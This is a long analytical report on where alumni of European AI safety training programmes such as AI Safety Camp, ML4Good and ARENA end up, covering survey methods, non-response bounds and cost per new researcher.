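# Where alumni of European AI safety training programmes end up

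## Who is counted, and how

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Since 2018, bootcamps, camps, fellowships, courses and student groups in Europe have trained people to enter it. The training mostly lasts between a week and three months and doesn't lead to a degree, so the obvious way to judge a programme is by what its alumni, the people who completed it, do afterwards. Some move to London or San Francisco. Others start a PhD, write policy briefs, found an organisation or return to their previous job.

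It is hard to work out how many alumni ended up where because nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety. The programmes do most of the counting themselves, and each has its own definition of a job in the field, so 75% at one programme can mean something quite different from 75% at another.

### Four kinds of programme

A bootcamp teaches full-time for days or weeks. ML4Good (2026) advertised four for September and October 2026, one in the UK and three in France. Each lasted eight days, housed about 20 people and was free apart from travel. The organisers wanted applicants who had already taken a first step, such as an online course or a university group, and were now looking for a fellowship, a job or a project of their own. Carolina Oliveira, then at ML4Good, told Gaspar that the early camps drew mostly students, and that the organisation had since sought people with work experience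 because they are easier to place. That shift affects the alumni figures, because a master's student who attends a bootcamp may well still be studying a year later, and so be neither in the field nor out of it.

Participants in a project camp work part-time over several months. AI Safety Camp ran online from January to April 2026. Someone with an idea and some research experience applies to lead a project, the organisers help turn the idea into a plan, and the lead then picks a team from applicants. The camp therefore serves two career stages, with leads who have done research before and team members who are finding out whether they like it. In its funding appeal, the camp describes its participants as up-and-coming researchers "outside the Bay Area and London hubs".

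Fellowships are the programmes most like a job. Fellows spend a few months on one piece of work, usually full-time and with a stipend, under a mentor or on a project proposed by a host organisation. The next round at ERA in Cambridge starts in January 2027, lasts ten weeks and pays £10,000. ERA's *About the Fellowship* lists being 18 or older as the only formal entry requirement, and the organisers say they welcome researchers at any stage, as well as lawyers, economists and security people who want to switch fields. In practice, fellowships tend to come late in the sequence. LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week programme in London, looks for people who hope to join a technical safety team within a year.

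Student groups and introductory courses come first and require the least commitment. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) has run a six-week AI policy reading group, with weekly meetings of five to eight people. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses of 25 to 30 hours in groups of about eight. It has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022, including those who took its biosecurity course.

Very different programmes are called fellowships. CAISH called its reading group the "AI Safety Policy Fellowship", and NAISI, a student group in Nottingham, calls its introductory courses fellowships on its website, *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group*. "Fellowship" on a CV can mean six weekly meetings or thirteen weeks of full-time research, so anyone who counts fellows from CVs has to distinguish between them.

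Many people also move from one kind of programme to another. A student might join a reading group, attend a bootcamp the following summer and then win a fellowship. If she ends up at a safety organisation, all three programmes can accurately list her as a success, but adding up their alumni would count her three times.

### What "European" can mean

"European" can describe where a programme takes place, where its participants come from, or where they settle. In this report, "European programme" on its own means one run from or held in Europe, including the UK, regardless of participants' nationality.

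Programmes based in Europe also recruit people from elsewhere. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London, and its advertisement on Harvard's careers site, *AI Safety Research Fellow*, offers support for travel from the US. Students at Purdue University in Indiana received Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026). That programme brings people to Cambridge for one week, pays for their flights and visas, and runs the rest remotely. BlueDot has participants all over the world and a second office in San Francisco, so it is European mainly because its headquarters are in London.

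ML4Good's camps, by contrast, are meant for people from the region where they take place, partly to save travel and partly to build local communities, according to its *Autumn '26 Re-application* form. Most participants at the French and British camps should therefore already live in Europe. But ML4Good also announced camps in Canada and South Africa for spring 2026, so a figure for all ML4Good alumni includes people who never trained in Europe.

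How alumni are counted matters most for the question people tend to care about, which is whether Europe trains AI safety researchers and then loses them to California. If an American spends nine weeks at a London programme and returns home to San Francisco, Europe has not lost a researcher, but in a table of current addresses she looks identical to a German who moved to San Francisco after the same programme. Telling them apart requires knowing where each person lived before, and few programmes publish even where their alumni live now.

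### Five destinations

The first destination category is London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and it is defined only by location. The two are grouped because AI safety employers cluster there, including frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. London also has the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that houses several training programmes and research groups. For someone from Lisbon, moving to London is very different from moving to the Bay Area, so it is better to count the two separately wherever a source allows it.

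European academia covers PhD students, postdocs and staff at universities and research institutes in Europe. Policy work means a job in government, an EU institution or a think tank that tries to shape the rules on AI. Founders include people who started very small organisations, and a new organisation in this field often consists of two people funded by a grant.

Leaving the field is the hardest outcome to define. In principle it covers alumni who no longer work on AI safety or AI policy. But someone who took a 25-hour course out of curiosity and kept her job at a bank never entered the field, so it would be odd to say she left. Jobs at frontier labs are harder still to classify, because people in the field disagree about whether they help. AI Safety Camp's published list of positions taken by its alumni includes one job at OpenAI, with a note that the organisers consider such positions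 "net negative". Another programme might present the same job as a success.

The five categories overlap. Pivotal reported 129 alumni from seven cohorts and named some of the places they had gone. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A job there is in London and, on most readings, in policy, though a researcher who spends the day attacking models might not call it that. Other alumni went to GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* also fits both categories, since it brings fellows to London for three months to work on projects proposed by bodies such as UK AISI. Some Pivotal alumni founded organisations, and they can also be counted by where those organisations are based. Others began PhDs at Oxford, EPFL in Switzerland and the Max Planck institutes in Germany, which are all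 in European academia, or at Stanford, which is academia in the Bay Area.

The shares for the five destinations can therefore add up to more than 100%. They can also add up to less, since some alumni, such as an engineer at a safety nonprofit in Prague, fit none of them.

### Three ways of counting

A survey on the last day is the easiest to run and can get answers from nearly everyone, because participants are all still there. But they haven't started their next jobs, so organisers learn only how much they liked the programme and what they plan to do. Plans to work in AI safety are weak evidence of where people end up, and satisfaction scores are weaker still. Pivotal, whose fellows rated its quality 8.8 out of 10, itself warns that such scores are easy to game. ML4Good has its participants agree in advance to fill in surveys after the camp, but Oliveira told Gaspar that they sign nothing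 formal and that there isn't much follow-up beyond the occasional meetup or update.

Alumni surveys go out months or years after a programme ends, when people have careers to report but many have stopped reading the programme's emails. MATS, a large research fellowship based in Berkeley, surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and Richards reports that 46% of them (72 people) replied. Without the response rate, a survey's percentages are very hard to interpret. Respondents also describe their own work. Some MATS alumni said they were doing independent alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), which might mean a funded year of serious research or a gap between jobs.

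Profile tracking means looking alumni up on LinkedIn, personal websites and publication lists and recording what they seem to be doing. It reaches people who ignore surveys, and because LinkedIn profiles usually name a city, it is the best of the three methods for finding out where people live. Its weaknesses are stale profiles, people with no profile, and judgement calls about what counts as AI safety work. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, covers only those who had posted their fellowship on LinkedIn. Its author used AI tools to extract the data, decided case by case who worked in AI safety, and asked readers to treat the results as a rough indication. The sample probably over-represents people who stayed in the field, since they have more reason to list the fellowship than people who left.

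BlueDot Impact combined several methods to follow up participants in its 2022 AI alignment course. It searched LinkedIn, personal sites and blog posts, then added a survey in January 2024. Its staff also used the application forms to estimate how many participants had worked on AI safety before the course, as a baseline for the later figure. Rather than use their own staff, AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned an outside firm, Arb Research, for the study by Holton and Yagudin.

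A percentage can be a share of all alumni, of those who were traced, or of those who answered. Some counts have no such total to compare against. AI Safety Camp's list, for example, covers what the organisers call "just the positions we know about", so it gives only a minimum.

### What a low response rate does to a percentage

There is an exact way to say how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose a share r of the alumni answer a survey, and a share p of those who answer work in the field. Call the share among the silent q. Then the true share for everyone is

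r × p + (1 − r) × q

The survey gives the response rate, r, and the share of respondents who work in the field, p, but not the share of non-respondents who do, q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the true share of alumni working in the field lies between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) derives this range for election polls, and Coppock et al. (2017) find such worst-case bounds in a statistics textbook from 1977.

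Suppose a hypothetical programme has 100 alumni, of whom 40 answer its survey and 30 of those work in the field. The programme reports that 75% of respondents work in the field, but the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 60 who didn't answer do, to 90%, if all of them do.

The width of that range is 1 − r, the share of alumni who didn't answer, and it doesn't depend on the programme's size. A programme with 1,000 alumni and 400 answers has the same 60-point range. Pollsters also have to worry about whether the people they called are representative, but an alumni survey normally goes to everyone, so most of the statistical problem is non-response.

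If the programme had to publish a single number, Dominitz and Manski would have it report the midpoint of the 30% to 90% range. That figure, 60%, can be wrong by at most 30 points, while 75% could be wrong by 45. Choosing the midpoint limits the largest possible error, but it is no evidence that the true share is near 60%.

Both ends of the range are unrealistic, because 60 alumni who didn't reply would hardly ever all have done the same thing. The range narrows under the fairly mild assumption that people who ignored the survey are no more likely to work in the field than people who answered it. This seems plausible, since those with good news have more reason to reply, though the survey can't confirm it. If it holds, q is at most p, and the top of the range falls from 90% to the headline figure of 75%.

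Extra work can narrow the range with less guessing. Suppose the organisers look up the 60 alumni who didn't reply and find clear profiles for 20, of whom 8 work in the field and 12 don't. Now 38 people are known to work in the field, 40 are still unknown, and the range is 38% to 78%. Or the organisers could draw 15 of the 60 at random and spend a few days phoning them until every one replies, a technique that Coppock et al. discuss as double sampling. If 5 of the 15 work in the field, the best guess for all 60 is 20, and the estimate for the whole programme is 50%, subject to the error that comes with a sample of 15.

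## AI Safety Camp: an outside study of its participants

AI Safety Camp grew out of Linda Linsefors's search for people to do research with. In November 2017 she went to a conference in London to look for a solution, and while talking to people there she formed a vague plan for a research retreat. She found co-organisers there and on Facebook, and in April 2018 they held the first camp in a hostel on Gran Canaria. According to the organisers' report, 32 people applied, 25 got a place and 21 came. They formed five teams, read up on their topics online for about six weeks, and then worked together for ten days. The camp cost €11,572, not counting a few things the organisers paid for themselves.

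The same report has the earliest data on alumni careers. A month after the camp, at least two participants had changed their plans towards working on AI safety, and another eight felt more motivated or more confident about research. The organisers added that many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came. Anyone who has since tried to measure the camp's effect has run into the same problem, because people who apply are usually heading into AI safety already.

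A second camp followed in Prague in October 2018, which AI Safety Camp advertised as seven weeks of online study and ten days in person. The third met in a Spanish hotel, and the fourth had to move online at short notice because of COVID. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, wrote on AI Safety Camp's 2025 fundraising page that he considers the third and fourth camps the lowest-quality editions so far. The camp was still online for its eleventh edition in early 2026, when participants worked ten hours a week on 27 projects, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*. It grew from 32 team members in the fourth camp to 130 in the ninth.

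The organisers paid Arb Research, a research consultancy, $10,000 to find out what the camp had achieved. Holton and Yagudin's assessment, from January 2024, is nearly three years old but still the most open study of its kind. They give the counts behind most of their percentages, so readers can redo the sums and disagree with the results.

The evaluators wanted to know how many people had become AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, not where alumni live. They focused on this because they thought a short programme for newcomers was unlikely to have a bigger effect. They surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 responses, about 10% of everyone who had taken part. They also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They chose these camps because enough time had passed for later work to appear, and because all three ran online and so were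 similar.

### From 101 people to eight

Holton and Yagudin compared what the 101 had published before and after the camp. They found that 21 of them (20.8%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety beforehand and at least one thing afterwards, not counting papers from the camp project itself or from follow-up work on it.

If the camp had caused all 21 of those careers, it would have turned a fifth of its participants into researchers. Holton and Yagudin call that reading optimistic, and they are surely right, since many participants are early in their careers and people who want to do research tend to publish a first paper eventually, whether or not they attended a camp. Holton and Yagudin therefore excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

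Counting publications can both overstate and understate how many participants work on AI safety. The count includes publications on AI in general, so a student who wrote one ordinary machine-learning paper after the camp could be among the 21. Policy advisers, engineers and people who run organisations often publish little or nothing, so the count misses them. The second step excludes people with research experience, so it would remove a machine-learning PhD student who switched to safety because of the camp, although she may be the sort of recruit the field wants.

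Holton and Yagudin counted 48 of the 101 participants as having some publication on AI or AI safety. More than half of these, 27 people, are not among the 21 because they had either published before they came or published only work connected with their camp project. If blog posts and other written work count too, the total rises to 67. A programme could therefore have reported, roughly accurately, the more flattering figure that two thirds of its participants went on to write about AI.

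### What 24 answers can tell

Among the 24 people who answered the survey, four (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Holton and Yagudin suspected that people with strong feelings about the camp, good or bad, were likelier to reply. They therefore also worked out a floor, which assumes that the camp converted none of the people who didn't answer. Four out of all 249 participants is 1.6%. (Elsewhere in the assessment they write of five respondents who called the camp pivotal, which would make the floor 2%.)

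The share would be as high as 92% (229 of 249) if the camp had been pivotal for all 225 people who didn't answer. That is implausible, but with a response rate this low, the survey is a poor guide to how many participants the camp was pivotal for.

The same goes for its most quotable result, that 17 of the 24 respondents (71%) either worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Across all participants, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. The category is also broad, since it counts someone with a full-time bank job and a weekend safety project the same as a full-time researcher. One respondent had left the field and one still hoped to get in. People who have left are probably the least likely to reply, so one departure in 24 may overstate retention.

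The survey is more informative about how the camp helped people who stayed involved. Of 20 respondents, 14 listed their camp work on later applications, and two of those thought it was crucial to getting a grant or a job. About 30% of respondents gave the camp the top score for how much it helped their career.

### From a rate to a price

Holton and Yagudin's four estimates were 20.8%, 16.7%, 7.9% and 1.6%. They considered 7.9% the most reasonable because it didn't depend on who chose to answer and it excluded the people who would most obviously have become researchers anyway. From this they estimated, with 70% confidence, that a camp run the same way would convert 5–10% of its participants.

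That range is probably too narrow. Eight out of 101 is a small count, and chance alone produces a 70% interval of roughly 5% to 11%, about the range they gave. Their range therefore doesn't account for the possibility that they misjudged some of the eight, and it is hard to tell from a CV what someone would have done without the camp. If three of the eight would have entered the field anyway, the rate falls to 5%.

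Holton and Yagudin calculated the cost per new researcher by dividing a year's budget by the number of people converted into researchers. They used the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed about 100 participants.

| Yearly budget | Cost per new researcher at 5% | Cost per new researcher at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

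Their summary gives the two middle values, $12,000 to $30,000. Both are lower than the $53,000 they estimated for a year's grant to someone learning to do safety research, or the $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work. They tentatively concluded that paying to create a new researcher does slightly more good than funding a typical project, but warned that this depends heavily on one's views about the field.

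The cost per new researcher depends just as heavily on which conversion rate is used. It is about $187,000 with a rate of 1.6% and the larger budget, and about $3,000 with a rate of 20.8% and the smaller budget. The calculation also applies a conversion rate from three past camps to budgets for future camps, which were planned to be bigger and organised differently. It leaves out participants' time, which is a large part of the resources used by a part-time programme that pays small stipends or none.

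A commenter writing on behalf of MATS, the Berkeley fellowship, objected to comparing the $40,000 cost of training a good researcher with the $80,000 cost of hiring one. He argued that funders can't choose to hire good researchers if the field has none available until somebody trains them. He thought a shortage of training and mentorship, more than a shortage of money, limited the number of researchers. If he is right, the camp's low cost matters less than how much useful training it provides.

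### Named careers, and what would have happened otherwise

Holton and Yagudin also describe some of the people they counted, with their jobs as of January 2024. Among respondents who called the camp pivotal, they thought the typical case was Gavin Leech, a PhD student in AI at the University of Bristol, and the most impactful was Lucius Bushnaq, a research scientist at the safety organisation Apollo Research. Of the eight from the publication count, they considered Fabien Roger, at Redwood Research, the typical case and Alex Mallen, at EleutherAI, the most impressive. Rai Pokorny had gone from software engineering at Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team, though they believed the camp had played a smaller part in his move.

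The five had gone to quite different places. Bristol is a European university and Apollo is in London, while Redwood and OpenAI are in the Bay Area. EleutherAI began as an online collective, so you can't tell much from a job there about where someone lives. But the study chose these five as illustrations, so their careers don't show how many of the other participants went to each kind of place.

Bushnaq has since written on the camp's 2025 fundraising page that without the camp he would likely have started working in AI safety a year or more later, and might plausibly never have done so. A yes-or-no count of converts can't record that answer. On the same page, JJ Hepburn thinks the camp brought forward his full-time work in the field by at least 18 months, and Ariel Gil guesses at least a year. They were all writing in support of a fundraiser, so their accounts probably lean favourable. Still,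 if the camp mostly gets people into the field sooner, Holton and Yagudin's method both overcounts and undercounts. It credits the camp with the whole career of someone who would have arrived a year later, and with nothing for the eight respondents who only needed a nudge.

Earlier interviews support the idea that most participants were already moving towards alignment work before the camp. For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent alignment researcher interviewed a sample of participants and mentors and found that many had already spent one to three years thinking about alignment. He thought the camp was most useful for letting people test whether research suited them, and next for giving them something to show employers. Participants generally felt surer afterwards that they could contribute, but he couldn't separate this from the fact that the camp attracts people who are already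 getting more involved. Some discovered that alignment research wasn't for them, which he considered a kind of success, though a count of new researchers would treat them as failures.

### The dispute over the camp

The assessment appeared while the camp was running out of money, so people read it partly as an argument for donating. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers' fundraising appeal from early 2024, a critic named Thomas objected that the camp had commissioned the study of itself. Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Leech, are also alumni of the camp, and according to a disclosure in the assessment, both they and the organisers could comment before publication. One author had therefore attended the camp, and the "typical" researcher it produced was a co-founder of Arb.

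Ellen replied that Leech had deliberately stood back and put in charge Holton, who had no connection with the camp. Ellen still called the concern valid and agreed it was reason enough to "take the report with a grain of salt". Linsefors said she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation, partly to test their own beliefs, and hadn't tried to influence the result.

The conflict of interest matters less here than it would in a study that printed only its conclusions. Holton and Yagudin led with 5–10% rather than the more flattering 71% from the survey, and readers who distrust their judgement about the eight can make their own estimate from the 21. The main weakness is that readers can't check that judgement without knowing who all eight people are.

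Thomas also argued that they should have added up the value of alumni's research instead of counting the alumni who do any, because a few researchers produce most of the valuable work in a field. He noted that all but two of the papers on the camp's list dated from 2021 or earlier. Linsefors answered that the list covered only the direct output of camp projects, and that alumni had published plenty elsewhere. She agreed that it would count heavily against the camp if it had no very successful alumni. She said it did have some, but she was less sure how many would have succeeded without it. She also mentioned one recent participant who regretted joining and would rather have spent the time learning other things.

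Grants to camp projects are at least consistent with Thomas's point that a few people matter most. AI Safety Camp lists 11 projects that later raised about $1.4 million in total, roughly two thirds of which went to two projects. One, a policy project from the eighth camp, received $594,000. The other received $305,000, the same sum Ellen reports for a project he leads.

The most damaging criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund. He still thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp. But he found only a small fraction of the people and projects lined up for a later edition exciting, and he recommended against funding it. He didn't think the record of past camps was a good guide to the new ones, and he faulted Arb for seeming to assume otherwise in its assessment.

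Linsefors replied on the 2025 fundraising page that this was one person's opinion, and that the camp had always hosted a wide range of directions. She wrote that because the camp can grow easily, it accepts any project that meets a minimum standard. As a result, she said, any expert will dislike most of the list, but experts would disagree about which projects are good. She also argued that people learn more from a mediocre project than from being left to themselves.

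Habryka was judging plans, whereas Holton and Yagudin were counting what people did afterwards, so both could be right. The 7.9% comes from camps that ended by 2022, one of which Ellen himself ranks among the worst. It is weak evidence about a camp four times the size that lets less experienced people lead projects. Another commenter made a similar complaint about the past camps, saying they had differed too much to evaluate together. Arb replied that this was why it trusted the publication count more than the survey, since the count covers three fairly similar camps. It also hoped to repeat the analysis on the much larger eighth camp, which would be the best way to find out whether Habryka was right.

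### The camp's own records

Besides paying for the study, the organisers keep a list of jobs that alumni have taken. They update it when somebody has the time, using LinkedIn profiles and what people tell them. The list has had gaps, and at one point the records showed only two alumni at Apollo. After Bushnaq pointed out that several of his colleagues were alumni, an organiser found six there, including Apollo's two co-founders.

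By January 2025 the camp was reporting that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations. Its list contains 29 positions described as jobs, one contract, four scholarships, seven internships and at least 16 founders. The entries other than founders total 41, so the 43 jobs probably include internships and scholarships. One person may also account for several entries, for example by doing an internship and later getting a job. The list has seven more jobs and three more founders than the version Holton and Yagudin quoted a year earlier, and none of the additions is at a frontier lab.

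Positions never seem to be removed from the list, which still includes seven at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in April 2024. The list therefore records jobs that alumni have held at some point, and can't be used to count how many of them work in the field today. It also includes employers but not where the alumni lived before or live now.

That is a particular problem for an online camp. In the editions Holton and Yagudin tracked, people could take part from any country with an internet connection. For the tenth edition, the organisers budgeted for up to 28 stipends of $1,000 for team members in low-income countries. Their 2026 appeal mentions India as one place newcomers come from. So alumni who work outside Europe did not necessarily move away from it. One testimony does mention a move to a European policy job. Marcel Mir joined the ninth camp just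 after a master's degree in technology law and worked on a way for AI companies to disclose their training data under EU rules. In 2025 he wrote that he was about to move to Brussels to work at the Center for Democracy and Technology.

Since then the camp has published more about its projects than about its people. AI Safety Camp (2025) describes the output of the tenth edition and says that projects helped some team members move into full-time safety work, but not how many. The 2026 fundraising appeal cites jobs and new organisations from 11 editions but gives no new count, and the event listing for the eleventh camp repeats the old figures of 43 and 10. Linsefors said in 2024 that a second Arb report would include interviews with the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them. The organisers quote no findings from it in their 2025 or 2026 appeals.

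## ML4Good: short residential bootcamps and their alumni survey

An ML4Good bootcamp lasts about eight days, far less than AI Safety Camp. The programme began in France in 2022 as an experiment by EffiSciences, whose AI unit later became the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA). The founder wanted to know what gets people to commit to AI safety for the long term, and tried hackathons, talks, online courses and a bootcamp. Oliveira told Gaspar that the bootcamp was the most cost-effective of these, but she gave no figures for the comparison.

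At first, individuals organised ML4Good camps on their own initiative. ML4Good later became an organisation with full-time staff and had run 11 ten-day camps, according to its job advert for a *Governance Curriculum Developer and Lead Instructor*. Oliveira mentioned 12 camps in a single year. At 20 people each, that is 240 participants, close to CeSIA's figure of 250 a year.

### Choosing people who already plan to work on AI safety

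A typical camp gets 130 to 150 applications. The organisers interview about 40 people for 15 minutes each and accept about 20, roughly one applicant in seven. They added the interview because applicants can now use a language model to write a convincing application. Most of the interview questions are about motivation and plans, which Oliveira said matter more than technical background.

Selecting people who intend to work on AI safety is a reasonable way to fill a camp, but it makes the results hard to interpret, because some of them would have ended up in the field without the camp. To estimate the camp's effect, ML4Good would need to know how many, and it can't learn that by surveying alumni, since they all attended.

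*Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* shows how hard it is to tell how much a camp contributes to a participant's later career. Its author, an Indian professional living in Germany, had experience in project management and none in machine learning. They had already learned from a book that AI governance was a possible career, and they found the camp on a job board. They went partly to test the arguments about AI risk among people who take them seriously. If they later get a job in the field, the camp may deserve much of the credit, or it may have been a useful week for someone already heading that way.

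The move from students towards professionals makes it harder to compare placement rates between years. Professionals are easier to place, and Oliveira mentioned that ML4Good's board expects powerful AI soon and wants people who can contribute without doing several fellowships first. If recent camps have a higher placement rate than the early ones, that may be because ML4Good recruited people who were closer to getting a job, rather than because the teaching improved.

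### What a camp costs

The average camp costs about €30,000, or €1,500 a participant. Of the camps Oliveira mentioned, the cheapest cost €22,000 for 20 people (€1,100 each) and the most expensive cost about €40,000 for 26 (roughly €1,540 each). Most of the money goes on camp staff, including teachers, teaching assistants and a chef, and the venue is the next largest expense. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* page records a grant of $140,382, enough for four or five camps at the average price.

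The cost per placement is the cost per participant divided by the placement rate. If one person in a camp of 20 gets a job in the field, the cost per placement is €30,000. It falls to €15,000 with two placements and €6,000 with five. Holton and Yagudin estimated that AI Safety Camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, so ML4Good would do about as well if each camp produced one or two people who would otherwise have done something else. That is a low bar for a group of 20, but the comparison depends heavily on whether the people placed would have entered the field without the camp.

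The real cost is probably somewhat higher than €1,500. Oliveira was describing a camp's budget, which may not include the salaries of the organisation's two full-time employees. The figure also excludes participants' time, which is eight days plus 10 to 20 hours of preparation. A student on holiday may not mind, but a professional might have to use a third of their annual leave.

### The impact assessment

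ML4Good published an impact assessment in 2026 that it had previously used privately in a funding application. Its programme director, Jack S, announced it the next day in a comment on an audit of training programmes, and said the audit had partly prompted ML4Good to publish.

According to his comment, the assessment gives the alumni survey's response rate, includes an attempt to extrapolate to people who didn't answer, reports a cost per outcome that includes overheads, and sets out caveats beside the headline figure. That is more than most programmes publish. But the comment describes only the method and leaves out the placement rate, response rate and cost, so it gives no headline figure to which the bounds formula could be applied. It also doesn't mention whether the assessment splits alumni by country or type of job.

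The extrapolation could matter a great deal. If, hypothetically, half the alumni replied to a survey and 40% of respondents worked in the field, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. To get a single figure, the organisers have to assume something about the alumni who didn't reply, and the cost per placement depends on that assumption.

| Assumed share of non-respondents working in the field | Share of all alumni | Cost per placement at €1,500 a participant |
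|---|---|---|
| 40%, the same as respondents | 40% | €3,750 |
| 20%, half as many | 30% | €5,000 |
| None | 20% | €7,500 |

The most cautious assumption about non-respondents doubles the cost. Looking them up instead would take perhaps a week for a programme with a few hundred alumni.

Jack S also wrote that ML4Good chose its outcome measures before sending out the survey. This stops an organisation from reading the answers and then picking the definition of success that gives the best percentage. The protection is only partial, because ML4Good hadn't chosen the measures before the camps took place, and staff who have kept in touch with some alumni already have an idea of which definitions will make the programme look good. There is no sign that anyone at ML4Good took advantage of this, and a programme that decides to evaluate itself several years in can't really avoid the problem.

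The assessment has no comparison group either, which Jack S acknowledged. He said ML4Good would aim to include one for its next cohort. The organisers could draw it from the roughly 20 people per camp who reach the interview but aren't accepted.

### Names without numbers

ML4Good's calls for applicants list organisations where some alumni have gone. The call for the spring 2026 camps listed the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), the European Commission, MATS, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The summer call listed the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, instead of the Centre for Human-Compatible AI.

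These are good places to end up, and applicants may reasonably want to know that alumni have reached them, but the list doesn't show how likely that is. If the 12 camps Oliveira mentioned all went ahead after the first 11, ML4Good had roughly 450 alumni by the start of 2026. The six places named in the spring call would account for about 1% of those alumni if one person went to each, and 13% if ten did. The list would be the same in either case, and it doesn't show whether the other alumni stayed in the field.

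CeSIA grew out of the unit that started ML4Good, so alumni who work there have joined the people who trained them. Their jobs are weaker evidence than jobs elsewhere that other employers value the training, though they are real jobs and a bootcamp is a sensible place for a new organisation to find staff.

The other is MATS, which is itself a training programme. In the earlier job advert, ML4Good put it with Pivotal under "further programmes" that alumni had joined, and listed internships at Redwood Research, Timaeus and Mila separately from jobs. The 2026 calls list MATS among organisations where alumni have gone on to "roles". Some of these alumni may be on its staff, but if most are fellows, ML4Good is presenting a few more months of training in the same way as a job at the European Commission.

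The older list also included the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, so the two lists may refer to the same people. The organisations named tend to be more European and more focused on policy than AI Safety Camp's, and two of them, SaferAI and CeSIA, are in France. That might reflect where ML4Good alumni go, or equally what the organisers thought would appeal to applicants, most of whom live near a European camp.

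To find out, ML4Good would have to separate its European cohorts from the rest. This is easy for the early years, because every camp before the one in Brazil was held in Europe. Later totals mix regions with quite different opportunities. ML4Good's main example of success from the Brazilian camp is that participants started or revived four AI safety groups in Latin America. That may be what the organisers hoped for, but it isn't evidence of whether people trained in France stay there.

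## ARENA, LASR Labs and MATS: technical training in London

While ML4Good tries to run its camps near where participants live, ARENA, LASR Labs and MATS bring people to London from several continents for five weeks to four months. All three have used LISA as their base there. When LISA announced its office, it gave easier immigration requirements than in the US as a particular reason these programmes gather in the city.

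ARENA and MATS survey their participants at very different times. On the last day of the course, ARENA asks people what they are doing. MATS has surveyed people roughly five months after one programme ended, and has also run surveys that reach people two years on. LASR Labs publishes a percentage but doesn't say when it counted.

### ARENA on the last day

ARENA teaches programmers and scientists the machine learning they need for technical safety work. The five-week course starts with an optional week on neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) and evaluations (testing what a model can and will do). Participants spend the last week on a project and career advice.

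ARENA ran its eighth cohort, ARENA 8.0, from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It received 571 applications. Of the 27 people who started, one left partway through, and the other 26 filled in a survey on the last day. Six had a confirmed full-time job in AI safety starting within four months, and another six were in a hiring process. Eight were applying for jobs, and five planned to apply later. The remaining person was going into the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity instead.

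Everyone answered, so non-response isn't a problem. The six jobs did not result from the course, since all six people, according to ARENA, had their offers before it began. Two of the six hiring processes came about because the participants were at LISA for those weeks. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", but that is premature because neither person had been hired yet and either might have heard about the vacancy some other way.

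ARENA has asked similar questions since its fourth cohort, in autumn 2024.

| Cohort | People | Confirmed full-time job | In a hiring process | Applying / planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0, Sept–Oct 2024 | 33 | 4 | not given | 24 in total |
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 8 | not given | 13 / 6 |
| ARENA 6.0, Sept–Oct 2025 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 15 / 8 |
| ARENA 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | 29 | none reported | 4 | 14 / 11 |
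| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 8 / 5 |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. The categories for the 6.0 cohort overlap, so they add up to more than 27. ARENA's summary for 7.0 has 24 people applying or planning to apply, rather than 25, plus one who was working on alignment part-time and didn't want to go full-time.

The number of confirmed jobs ranges from none to eight per cohort and seems to depend mostly on who ARENA admitted. The 5.0 cohort included eight alignment researchers, and eight people finished with a job. In 8.0, eight people came from safety work or fellowships, and six finished with a job. The 6.0 cohort had only one safety researcher and finished with four jobs, while 7.0 had three and finished with none. The 7.0 participants gave the course the highest enjoyment rating in the table, 9.7 out of 10, so the table doesn't show that ARENA taught badly in early 2026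 and recovered by the summer.

In total, 22 of the 143 people in the table had a confirmed job on the last day. At least 11 of those jobs can't be due to the course: the six from 8.0 and most of the eight from 5.0, because ARENA says those people mostly had their offers when they arrived. Some came to get better at the job they were about to start. That leaves at most 11 people, or 8% of the total, who could have found a job during the five weeks. Hiring often takes longer than that, and people who do reinforcement learning exercises all day have little time for interviews, so the last-day survey is almost no evidence either way on whether ARENA gets people into the field.

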